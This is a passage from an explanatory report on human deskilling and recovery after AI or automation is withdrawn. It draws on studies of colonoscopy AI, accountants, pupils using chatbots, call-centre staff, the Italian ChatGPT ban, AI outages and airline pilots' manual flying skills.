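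The studies also differed in timing, because the AI had been removed in Norway but was still in use in Poland, where a doctor might work without it one day and with it the next. Pedersen and colleagues think the exposure was therefore stronger in Poland and that the effect may wear off once the AI is removed. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo co-authored both studies, so this is not a dispute between rival groups.

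### Lost skill or lapsed attention

A doctor who misses a flat adenoma after working with AI may have lost the skill to spot it, or may still have the skill but search less carefully after getting used to the machine's help. The detection rate is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a lot for reversing reliance on AI. Attention can return between one patient and the next, as soon as doctors know they will have no help, while a lost skill takes practice and perhaps a teacher to rebuild.

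The Polish figures fit a lapse better than a loss of skill. Doctors with 27 years of practice would be unlikely to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months, particularly as they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves told GI & Hepatology News that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

Experiments show that such lapses happen. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when the AI was on. In breast screening, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) describes an experiment in which ten British readers examined mammograms with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that, of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They evidently still had the skill,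 since they used it when reading alone. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had ten readers and used images chosen to contain many AI errors.

Doctors' performance with AI can also drop during the day and recover by the next. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With AI, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day. The researchers suspected that doctors tire of the alerts.

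In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues followed a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. This suggests that doctors don't always slacken when they alternate between working with and without AI. However, the study covered only one hospital, and ordinary learning over three years could have masked some loss of skill.

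A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the study found large adenomas significantly more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps, but it is hard to believe that boxes on a screen made experienced doctors overlook half of the invasive cancers. The study did not randomly assign patients to rooms with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching did not capture.

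Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a third reading, skill reallocation, in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study. Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps get less practice at spotting them and may put the effort into exposing more of the bowel or deciding what to do about a polyp. This need not harm patients, provided that hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. To that end, they recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it, which is sensible advice whichever reading is correct. But they also claim that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. It doesn't, because Budzyń and colleagues measured only what the doctors found, not where their effort went.

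### A trial that could separate them

Researchers would have to randomise the doctors as well as the patients. One group would work with AI for a year or more while a second group, in the same clinics and months, never used it. The second group would show the effect of events like the Polish screening suspension. The researchers would then remove the AI permanently and measure the first group's unaided work in the first week and at intervals over the following months. A lapse should fade quickly once the doctors know that the AI is not coming back, whereas skill that has declined should recover slowly with practice or, in a case of hysteresis, stay low until someone retrains the doctors.

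If a second doctor re-examined some of the patients straight away, researchers could count missed adenomas directly, and it would matter much less whether one group of patients had more adenomas. Researchers could also ask the doctors to look for polyps in recorded videos without AI. This would help distinguish lost skill from lapses of attention at work, because only doctors who had lost the skill should do worse than before. The videos would test how well doctors recognize polyps, but not how well they steer the camera.

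No published study comes close to this. Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. One such trial, the University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy Training With or Without Artificial Intelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, began in February 2026. It measures missed adenomas after the first year of training and again after the groups swap. It has ten participants, so it will detect only a large effect.

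### Trainees and other specialties

The Thessaly trial at least involves the right people for studying never-skilling. The Polish study could not address this because all of its doctors had learned colonoscopy long before the AI arrived. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that less experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It recommends that future research prioritise how well these doctors perform without AI after training. The Norwegian trial gives a first indication of this, but its inexperienced doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

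There is hardly any direct evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 for studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI and identified only the Polish study, even though the Norwegian trial had appeared in June. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The magazine The Pathologist describes deskilling as documented across several specialties, but the pathology experiment it reports measured how far pathologists followed wrong advice while using AI, rather than loss of skill.

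## What happens when an automated tool is withdrawn: accountants, pupils and call-centre staff

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies had worked with AI for only months when researchers measured how they performed without it. Accountants at a Finnish company had relied on one piece of software for about ten years when their managers dropped it in 2015. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with the accountants after the software was gone. The researchers called the company AccComp and the software FixSyst to keep everyone anonymous.

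### The step that nobody knew about

FixSyst handled fixed assets, the things a company keeps and uses for years, such as servers or furniture. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its lifetime, which is called depreciation. A Finnish company may record depreciation in its own accounts before claiming it on its tax return, so its accountants have to track the difference. Errors in this pile up over the years and become hard to trace. FixSyst calculated both sets of figures, filled in the tax forms and explained entries that the tax office was likely to query.

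AccComp, an IT firm with almost 1,000 employees, replaced FixSyst and its general accounting system with a single new system that did not automate fixed assets. The accountants had to work out depreciation themselves, usually in a spreadsheet. Management had ignored some of their requests for features, and the accountants could not ask for functions they had never noticed. One such function allocated depreciation differences to the assets. The people choosing the new package considered it a "luxury feature" and left it out.

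Nobody made the allocations by hand because nobody knew they had to. The accountants discovered the omission when the balance sheet stopped matching. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write that two years of allocations were missing by then, though an accountant they quote remembered noticing after one year.

This is latent deskilling, a loss of skill that nobody notices while the tool keeps working. Neither the auditors nor the tax office had complained about FixSyst's reports, and one accountant told the researchers, "You could trust the software doing things right." When tax law changed, the accountants went to training seminars but learned little, because they knew the vendor would build the changes into FixSyst. They also rarely opened the software's help pages, which explained the logic of each procedure.

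One of the two accountants responsible for fixed assets had done the work by hand before FixSyst but had forgotten how. The other had started with FixSyst and had never learned to do it by hand (never-skilling).

The evidence is thin. The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people, but only three of them, the two accountants and their manager, had used both FixSyst and its replacement. Since one of the accountants never had the skill, the evidence that anyone lost it rests largely on what one person remembered about her own ability. The missed allocations are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of their own skill. Accountants who had forgotten nothing would also have had some of this trouble, because the new system left them more to do by hand.

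### How the accountants recovered

The accountants studied the regulations and worked backwards from FixSyst's past output. They copied its ready-made tax form into a spreadsheet. FixSyst was still installed, so they could look up past cases and compare them with their new calculations. They solved problems together and wrote manuals, which they could also use to train newcomers. AccComp sent them on courses run by the chamber of commerce and, for the hardest cases, paid FixSyst's vendor for advice.

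So the loss was reversible, but one accountant who had spent most of her time on general accounting now spent most of it on fixed assets, which she disliked. The researchers did not measure how long the recovery took or how many errors remained. They also don't report whether the accountant who had forgotten the work picked it up faster than the one who had never learned it. That comparison would have been useful, because a society that has forgotten a skill may be much better off than one whose younger workers never had it.

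The recovery also depended on knowledge outside the company. AccComp had lost its expertise, but the vendor still employed specialists and the chamber of commerce still had people who could teach. If all companies in Finland had dropped such software in the same year, they would have competed for the same few experts. A country that withdrew an AI system everywhere at once would face the same shortage, unless it could hire from abroad.

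FixSyst was a system of fixed rules rather than AI in today's sense, so the accountants could work out its method by comparing its results with their own. People who lose a system based on a neural network might struggle to derive a method from its past answers, even if they kept them, because nobody wrote its rules down.

After AccComp's accountants regained the skill, their manager still favoured automation because he thought profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin. He was glad that his staff understood the work again and said that he could never undervalue know-how. The accountants had liked FixSyst and resented losing it.

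### A loop between reliance and skill

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues later turned the case into a general account of how such losses build up, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They drew a causal-loop model, a diagram of what increases or reduces what. In their model, relying on automation makes individuals and the whole organisation complacent. People become less aware of what the task involves, do less to keep up their competence, and check the results less carefully. This erodes their skill, which gives them more reason to rely on the automation.

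The events at AccComp fit the model well. The accountants were unaware of the allocations, learned little from their training and trusted reports they did not fully understand. The researchers also checked the model with professional accountants, which makes it more credible as a description, but people who recognise the pattern from their own work cannot confirm what caused it.

A loop of this kind can produce a threshold, but it doesn't have to. The diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its rate, so we can't tell from it alone whether skill would settle at a low level, vanish or return once the software was gone. At AccComp, removing the software forced people to practise, and practice rebuilt the skill. The skill might not have returned if nobody had been left to teach them.

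### Pupils with two kinds of chatbot

AccComp had no comparison group, unlike experiments in which researchers decide who gets the tool. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey and published it in the journal PNAS as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Pupils practised mathematics problems in class and then took an exam on the same material without help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version designed as a tutor, which drew on teachers' solutions and hints and guided pupils without giving them the answer. A control group had only their books and notes.

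In practice sessions, pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success. The pupils who had used the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less.

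Pupils who used the AI tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than pupils working from their notes. The result is usually reported as good news, and it is reassuring that the pupils lost nothing by using the tutor. But it also shows that practice scores with AI reveal very little about what pupils can do without it, even when the AI is carefully designed.

The open chatbot also got only about half of the problems right, while the tutor had the solutions, so some pupils may have done badly in the exam because they had learned a wrong method. The experiment cannot fully separate this from the harm of getting answers too easily.

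### Fifteen minutes of fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) removed that problem by giving their chatbot, GPT-5, the correct solution to every question. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had the chatbot in a sidebar and could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided.

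People who had used AI solved 57% of these, against 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, against 11%. Uneven exclusions might explain the gap in solving. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold that weak participants could easily meet with a chatbot. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. If the AI group had also lost 26%, and the extra people removed would all have scored zero at the end, the rest would have averaged about 75%, close to the control group's score. That assumption is extreme, but the first experiment can't rule it out.

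To address this problem, Liu and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which everyone took a short test before the AI became available. This time, similar shares of the two groups dropped out. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, against 89% in the control group, and skipped 8% against 1%.

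A quarter of an hour is too short for these adults to have lost the ability to add fractions. Part of the explanation is that the control group had just practised on similar problems while the others had mostly collected answers, which is a small-scale case of never-skilling. This explains the reading result less well, because five questions hardly teach anyone to read. Effort also played a part. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working something out feels more laborious than before. But even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. Participants were paid the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so they had little reason to persist, and an employee with a deadline might try harder.

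How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that asking for hints protects people. Those who had the chatbot but didn't use it solved 89%, far more than the control group. The chatbot can't have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that three easy questions beforehand did not reveal.

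The researchers tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning. They acknowledge this and say they also cannot tell whether the effect would grow or fade with daily use.

### Call-centre staff during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found the opposite in *Generative AI at Work*. They studied about 5,000 customer-support staff who answered technical questions by text chat for a software company. An AI system had learned from past conversations how the most successful staff dealt with customers. It suggested replies that staff could send, edit or ignore. Staff with the AI solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained most.

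The AI system sometimes failed and made no suggestions. During these outages, call-centre staff still finished chats faster than before they had the AI, particularly if they had used it for longer and had followed its advice closely. They had apparently learned from it, because if they had only been passing on its replies, their gains should have vanished when it failed.

The outages were short and not randomly assigned, and a customer whose chat finished quickly may not have got good advice. Still, this evidence comes from people doing real jobs who had used AI for far longer than Liu's participants, and it counts against any general rule that working with AI makes people perform worse without it.

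Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a distinction from the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff that helps explain why the results differ. A technology can automate a task, or it can "informate", which means giving its users knowledge about the task. FixSyst worked out of the accountants' sight. The call-centre system showed staff an expert's reply, which they had to read and decide whether to send before dealing with the customer's reaction. The same kinds of problem kept recurring, so staff had reason to remember a good answer. Pupils with the open chatbot could copy a solution without reading it.

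Making the knowledge available is evidently not enough. FixSyst had help pages, but the accountants could finish their work without opening them, whereas the call-centre staff could hardly avoid seeing the suggestions.

This does not explain why call-centre staff gained overall while pupils with the tutor neither gained nor lost. The comparison groups probably matter. Pupils without AI did practice problems after a lesson, which is already a good way to learn mathematics. New call-centre workers without AI learn by trial and error and may rarely see how the best colleagues handle a difficult customer, so AI had more to add.

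The gains might also be harder to sustain over the years. The system learned its replies from skilled people who had worked without it. When the company's software changes and customers have new problems, somebody has to work out the first good answer. Staff who have learned mainly by following suggestions may be less able to do that. Outages lasting a few hours at most wouldn't reveal this weakness.

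### Bans and large outages

When a government or a technical fault cuts many people off from AI at once, researchers can compare them with people who still have it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain. The records covered over 36,000 people for four working days before the ban and four after it.

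Overall, Italian programmers were as likely to produce something on a given day as before the ban. Users with newer accounts, whom the researchers treated as less experienced, became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of the code they proposed. Experienced users closed somewhat fewer issues, the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been distracting beginners or giving them code with faults they could not recognise. AI writes far better code now, so neither result would necessarily hold for a ban in 2026.

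During the ban, people could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, as well as Claude and Google's Bard. Interest in tools for getting round the block jumped within days. Most importantly, ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so even its earliest users had had little time to forget how to work without it.

The findings also changed between versions of the study. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), estimated that Italian output fell by around 50% for the first two working days and then returned to normal. The event is a weak basis for claims about dependence if one analysis can show output halving and the next can show no overall change. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of ChatGPT's longer-term effects on programmers, adds that such a short window leaves out whatever happened after the first few days.

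The failures of 3 September 2026 should have been a better test, because people had relied on AI for longer and had fewer alternatives. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down together, which Walker (2026) described as unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. According to Xinhua, the coding tools Codex and Claude Code also failed, during the American working morning. But nobody seems to have published figures on how much work people got done. GitHub records the time of every action, so researchers could still apply Kreitmeir and Raschky's method to that day, though many users never lost access and most of those who did regained it within hours.

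Outages will provide more chances to see what happens when an AI tool is withdrawn. Ookla, which analyses internet services, counted the days on which user complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times their normal level. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, the count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The rise may overstate the decline in reliability, because Ookla defined normal as each service's median over the whole period. A service that gained many users would collect more complaints by the end even if it failed no more often.

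### What people do when AI is briefly unavailable

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten office workers who frequently used chatbots were asked to go without them for four days and keep a diary. They ran into gaps in their work that the chatbot normally filled. They also rediscovered things they valued about doing the job themselves, but felt that using AI had become a norm they could hardly escape.

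Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. The experiment did not measure work, but participants described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

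When people lose a tool, they ask a colleague, find another tool or wait. This is good for them, but it makes dependence harder to measure, because steady output doesn't prove that they can do the work alone. Asking a colleague also works only while some colleagues still know the answer, and a country in which everyone had relied on AI for 20 years would have fewer people to ask.

People who dislike their own unaided work will be reluctant to give up AI, whether or not they have lost any skill. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a study in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks with and without AI. Those who had copied the AI's text were 21% less satisfied with their results when they returned to writing for themselves. This figure measures only their satisfaction, and their work may have been as good as before.

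### How long a withdrawal has to last

The studies that allow the firmest conclusions about cause and effect cover the shortest periods.

| People studied | Time with the tool | When researchers assessed work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two Finnish accountants and their manager | About ten years | One to two years after withdrawal |
| About 5,000 call-centre staff | Months | During outages |
| Over 36,000 programmers in four countries | Four months at most | Over the first four working days |
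| Nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils | A few lessons | Straight afterwards |
| 1,222 American adults | 10 to 15 minutes | Straight afterwards |

Short withdrawals may exaggerate a loss, because people are caught by surprise and might do better after a week of practice. The greater danger is that short tests miss losses that emerge over longer periods. Liu's participants had learned fractions at school without AI, and most of Italy's programmers had learned to code before ChatGPT existed. A test that lasts a morning or a week measures how well these people cope, not how well their successors will cope after training with AI from the beginning. The posts, the old program and the training courses all helped AccComp recover, but over ten years a company may get rid of all three.

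Vedant Das Swain of NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, and Koustuv Saha of the University of Illinois have proposed that organisations prepare for the withdrawal of an AI tool by imagining it. They presented the idea at a conference that ended in early September 2026, and NYU Tandon's *Research News* describes it. An organisation picks a workplace that uses AI and an event that removes the AI, such as a budget cut or a dispute with the vendor, then thinks through the aftermath. In one of their examples, a care home can no longer afford the system that plans its residents' care, and the staff discover that the knowledge they used to keep in spreadsheets, handwritten logs and their own heads is hard to recover. In another, a junior analyst who has spent two years reviewing risk assessments drafted by AI struggles to write one herself.

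Both examples are fictional, and the researchers do not claim to predict how often such events will happen. The exercise requires few resources and would probably expose dependencies that staff are already partly aware of. It would not have helped much at AccComp, because the accountants there could not have worried about losing a function they didn't know they had.

Switching FixSyst off as a test would have revealed the missing allocations only if AccComp had kept it off until somebody tried to reconcile the balance sheet. For the first few months without the software, the accountants complained about the extra work, but nothing seemed to be missing. A two-week trial would have shown that they could cope.

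## Airline pilots: keeping a rarely used skill alive by rule

The accountants at AccComp had months to relearn their work, but a pilot whose autopilot switches off in cloud has to take over within seconds. Regulators therefore make airline pilots return to the simulator regularly and prove that they can still fly, even though the automation nearly always works. Aviation tests whether rules can maintain a slow variable, in this case the skill of flying by hand.

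### What the automation took over

On a modern airliner, the flight director works out how the pilot should move the controls. The autopilot makes those movements, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. Before departure, the pilots enter the route into a flight management computer, which then tracks the aircraft's position, calculates times and fuel, and starts each new leg of the route. An alerting system identifies failures and often recommends a response. Pilots have automation engaged 90–95% of the time, according to *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. They often have no choice, because some airspace and approaches require it.

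When these systems fail, pilots have to read speed, height and direction from the basic instruments and move the controls themselves. They also have to keep track of where the aircraft is, remember what comes next and work out which instrument is wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes people worse at taking over from it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators control a continuous process from a control room, but she took some examples from aircraft.

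Her argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on a normal day. But skill fades without use. A practised operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while one who has only watched for years may overcorrect, and then can't tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the correction.

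Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. In an early description of never-skilling, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

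Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. In manually run plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a sudden failure leaves no time for this. Telling operators to watch more carefully doesn't help much, because nobody can concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They also can't check every decision the computer makes, because managers installed it to decide faster and better than people do.

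Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well.

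The argument is weaker where a process can be stopped. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines to find out which skills fade. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off the landing and climbing away) in a NASA simulator.

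Casner and colleagues tested hand control by switching off the autopilot and then the flight director, while leaving the route in the computer. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both off. Even so, on the arrival the pilots left their assigned course in only one of 48 cases. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in seven of 48 cases, against four of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that could easily be chance. They had more trouble with the missed approach, straying from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two manual settings. The researchers judged these skills rusty but largely intact.

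The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer. They had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four read a lower altitude from their chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where they had to break off the approach. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

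The researchers also secretly disabled the failure warnings and introduced three instrument faults. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

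Casner and colleagues attributed the navigation errors to disuse. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more of these errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers took this to suggest that these pilots had stopped following along when the computer navigated. But they measured wandering thoughts in the same simulator sessions as the errors, so the pilots may just have been inattentive that day. As with the colonoscopies, lost skill and lapsed attention are hard to separate. The researchers also had no earlier scores from the same pilots to compare.

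A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues summarise, filled that gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well by hand, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising faults. Both results concern people who first learned to fly by hand, and Casner and colleagues warn that their own result may no longer hold if airlines or flight schools cut that early training.

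### Recent practice

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline straight after their regular licence check. Each flew an approach and a missed approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. An examiner rated 22% of them as merely tolerable, meaning that their flying did not necessarily endanger the aircraft but other pilots should not copy it. None of the pilots had failed the licence check, so passing it apparently guarantees little more than a minimum standard.

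Total flying hours made no measurable difference. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44), and Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long experience. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because he appears, from his significance levels, to have used a one-sided test for recent practice but a two-sided test for career experience on less automated aircraft. A one-sided test counts only effects in the expected direction and is easier to pass. With two-sided tests for both, five of his measures are related to recent practice and six to career experience. Steady airspeed is still related only to recent practice, though, and poor airspeed control has contributed to many accidents.

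*Flying the Needles* also reports that recent practice predicts accurate hand-flying better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. This helps answer the objection to Ebbatson's result that good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, since a long-haul pilot's schedule limits the number of landings whatever the pilot would prefer. But the two groups can differ in other ways, such as age.

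Pilots do not reliably notice when their own hand-flying skills have declined. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Ebbatson's pilots were less confident, and 77% thought automation had made them worse at flying by hand.

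### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. They raised the nose until the aircraft stalled and did not recover, although the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died. In their final report, quoted in FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, the French investigators attributed the excessive control movements to startle and "the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". They said a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude had made this worse.

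The accident clearly illustrates the sudden takeover Bainbridge described, but it is poor evidence that pilots lose skills. Neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so this was closer to never learning a skill than to losing one. In Casner's simulator, 15 of 16 very experienced pilots also followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning, which suggests that the crew's initial difficulty was not unusual.

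### What regulators require and what they only recommend

In the United States, pilots who have not flown for six months may not fly on instruments, but they may still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying. Casner and colleagues think these limits reflect the finding that mental skills fade faster than manual control. Airline pilots must also return to the simulator for training and checks, usually twice a year.

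Regulators mostly recommend hand flying on ordinary flights rather than require it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, both drew airlines' attention to the practice in 2013. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines guidance on manual flying, and the FAA wants them to allow more of it and to avoid overly prescriptive automation policies. EASA is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages practice on ordinary flights "when feasible", asks airlines to assess carefully when it is suitable, and states that its recommendations are not mandatory. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

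Checks on this system have found problems. Hawkins's *US airline pilots are overreliant on automation, watchdog says* reports that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found the FAA was failing to ensure that airline pilots got enough training in manual flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that when a consultancy surveyed training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines, 30% admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026) ranks aircraft upset, such as an unintended steep bank or climb, as the greatest risk for airlines, and lists degraded manual flying skills among the factors that influence it.

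Airlines record data from their flights and flag those that stray outside set limits. Comments in the survey indicate that pilots who are afraid of being flagged leave the autopilot on. Monitoring the precision of each flight, a fast variable, therefore discourages pilots from maintaining a slow one, their manual flying skill. EASA recommends using the same data to decide how much manual flying to allow, which protects today's passengers but may make pilots more afraid of being flagged. The survey comments also suggest that less experienced pilots practise least, although they have the most to learn.

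### Whether required practice works, and what it costs

Accident statistics cannot show whether the rules work. IATA counts 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025 and attributes 63 to errors in manual handling. But flying became much safer over the period, so other improvements, including those due to automation, outweighed any loss of skill. In the fatal accidents since 2020, IATA found failures of communication, leadership and decision-making more often than failures of manual control. Since airlines everywhere must train and test their pilots, there is no untrained group to compare them with.

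The simulator studies give mixed evidence that practice helps. Ebbatson's results and *Flying the Needles* suggest that recent hand-flying does, but the seven pilots in Casner's study who had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, the weakness Bainbridge saw in simulator training, but seven pilots are too few to prove it. A proper test would randomly assign pilots to different amounts and kinds of practice and compare them a year later, which none of these studies did. Without such a test, regulators can justify requiring practice but can only estimate how much is enough.

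The time this training takes is easier to estimate than the money. *ASFT-Transformer*, a study of pilot fatigue, describes a six-hour training day at a Chinese airline, with four hours in the simulator and two for briefing and debriefing. Two such days a year would take 12 hours, about 2% of the 623 hours that Casner's pilots had flown on average in the previous year. The airline must also pay for simulators and instructors. Practice on ordinary flights costs little, but it adds to the crew's workload and may make the flight less precise. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes that developers have struggled for decades to find the cheapest way to maintain rarely used skills, especially in the armed forces, where a soldier may never perform some tasks for real.

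### Why this would be harder elsewhere

Before modern cockpit automation arrived, regulators had already limited how long pilots could go without flying, so they could build on an existing system. Examiners can also define the skill. Casner and colleagues could measure deviations in knots and feet, and when two examiners independently rated 16 of Ebbatson's flights, they agreed in 15 cases on whether the flying was merely tolerable. Simulators let pilots practise emergencies safely. A pilot who fails the check can lose the right to fly. Because the requirement applies to every airline, none can undercut its rivals by skipping it, which removes some of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect to erode human skills.

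Doctors who use AI have some of these advantages. They need a licence, and colonoscopy even has an accepted measure of skill, but doctors can generally keep their licence without being tested regularly with the AI off. *Simulation training in radiation oncology* contrasts pilots' continuing training with its own field's "one-off approach". *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons follow aviation's example by deliberately maintaining their ability to work without AI and having it assessed periodically. Hospitals could start these assessments with tasks they already know how to score.

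Call-centre staff, insurance assessors and most programmers usually have no licence that a regulator could withdraw for failing to work unaided. Much office work also lacks an agreed standard, since two competent analysts may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment. A simulator is easier to provide, because old cases with known outcomes can serve as one. AccComp could have had its accountants calculate depreciation by hand once a year, using the previous year's assets, though the exercise would probably have missed the forgotten allocations.

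## Programmers: the supply of future experts

Recurrent training can maintain a skill in pilots who already have it, but every profession also loses members to retirement and has to replace them. For a profession, the slow variable is the number of people who can do the work unaided. It depends on how many people enter, how much they learn in their first years and how long they stay. Programming is a good case to study because AI now writes much of the code that beginners used to learn by writing, and because programmers' tools record who wrote and who checked each change.

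### Braverman's thesis and the usual reply

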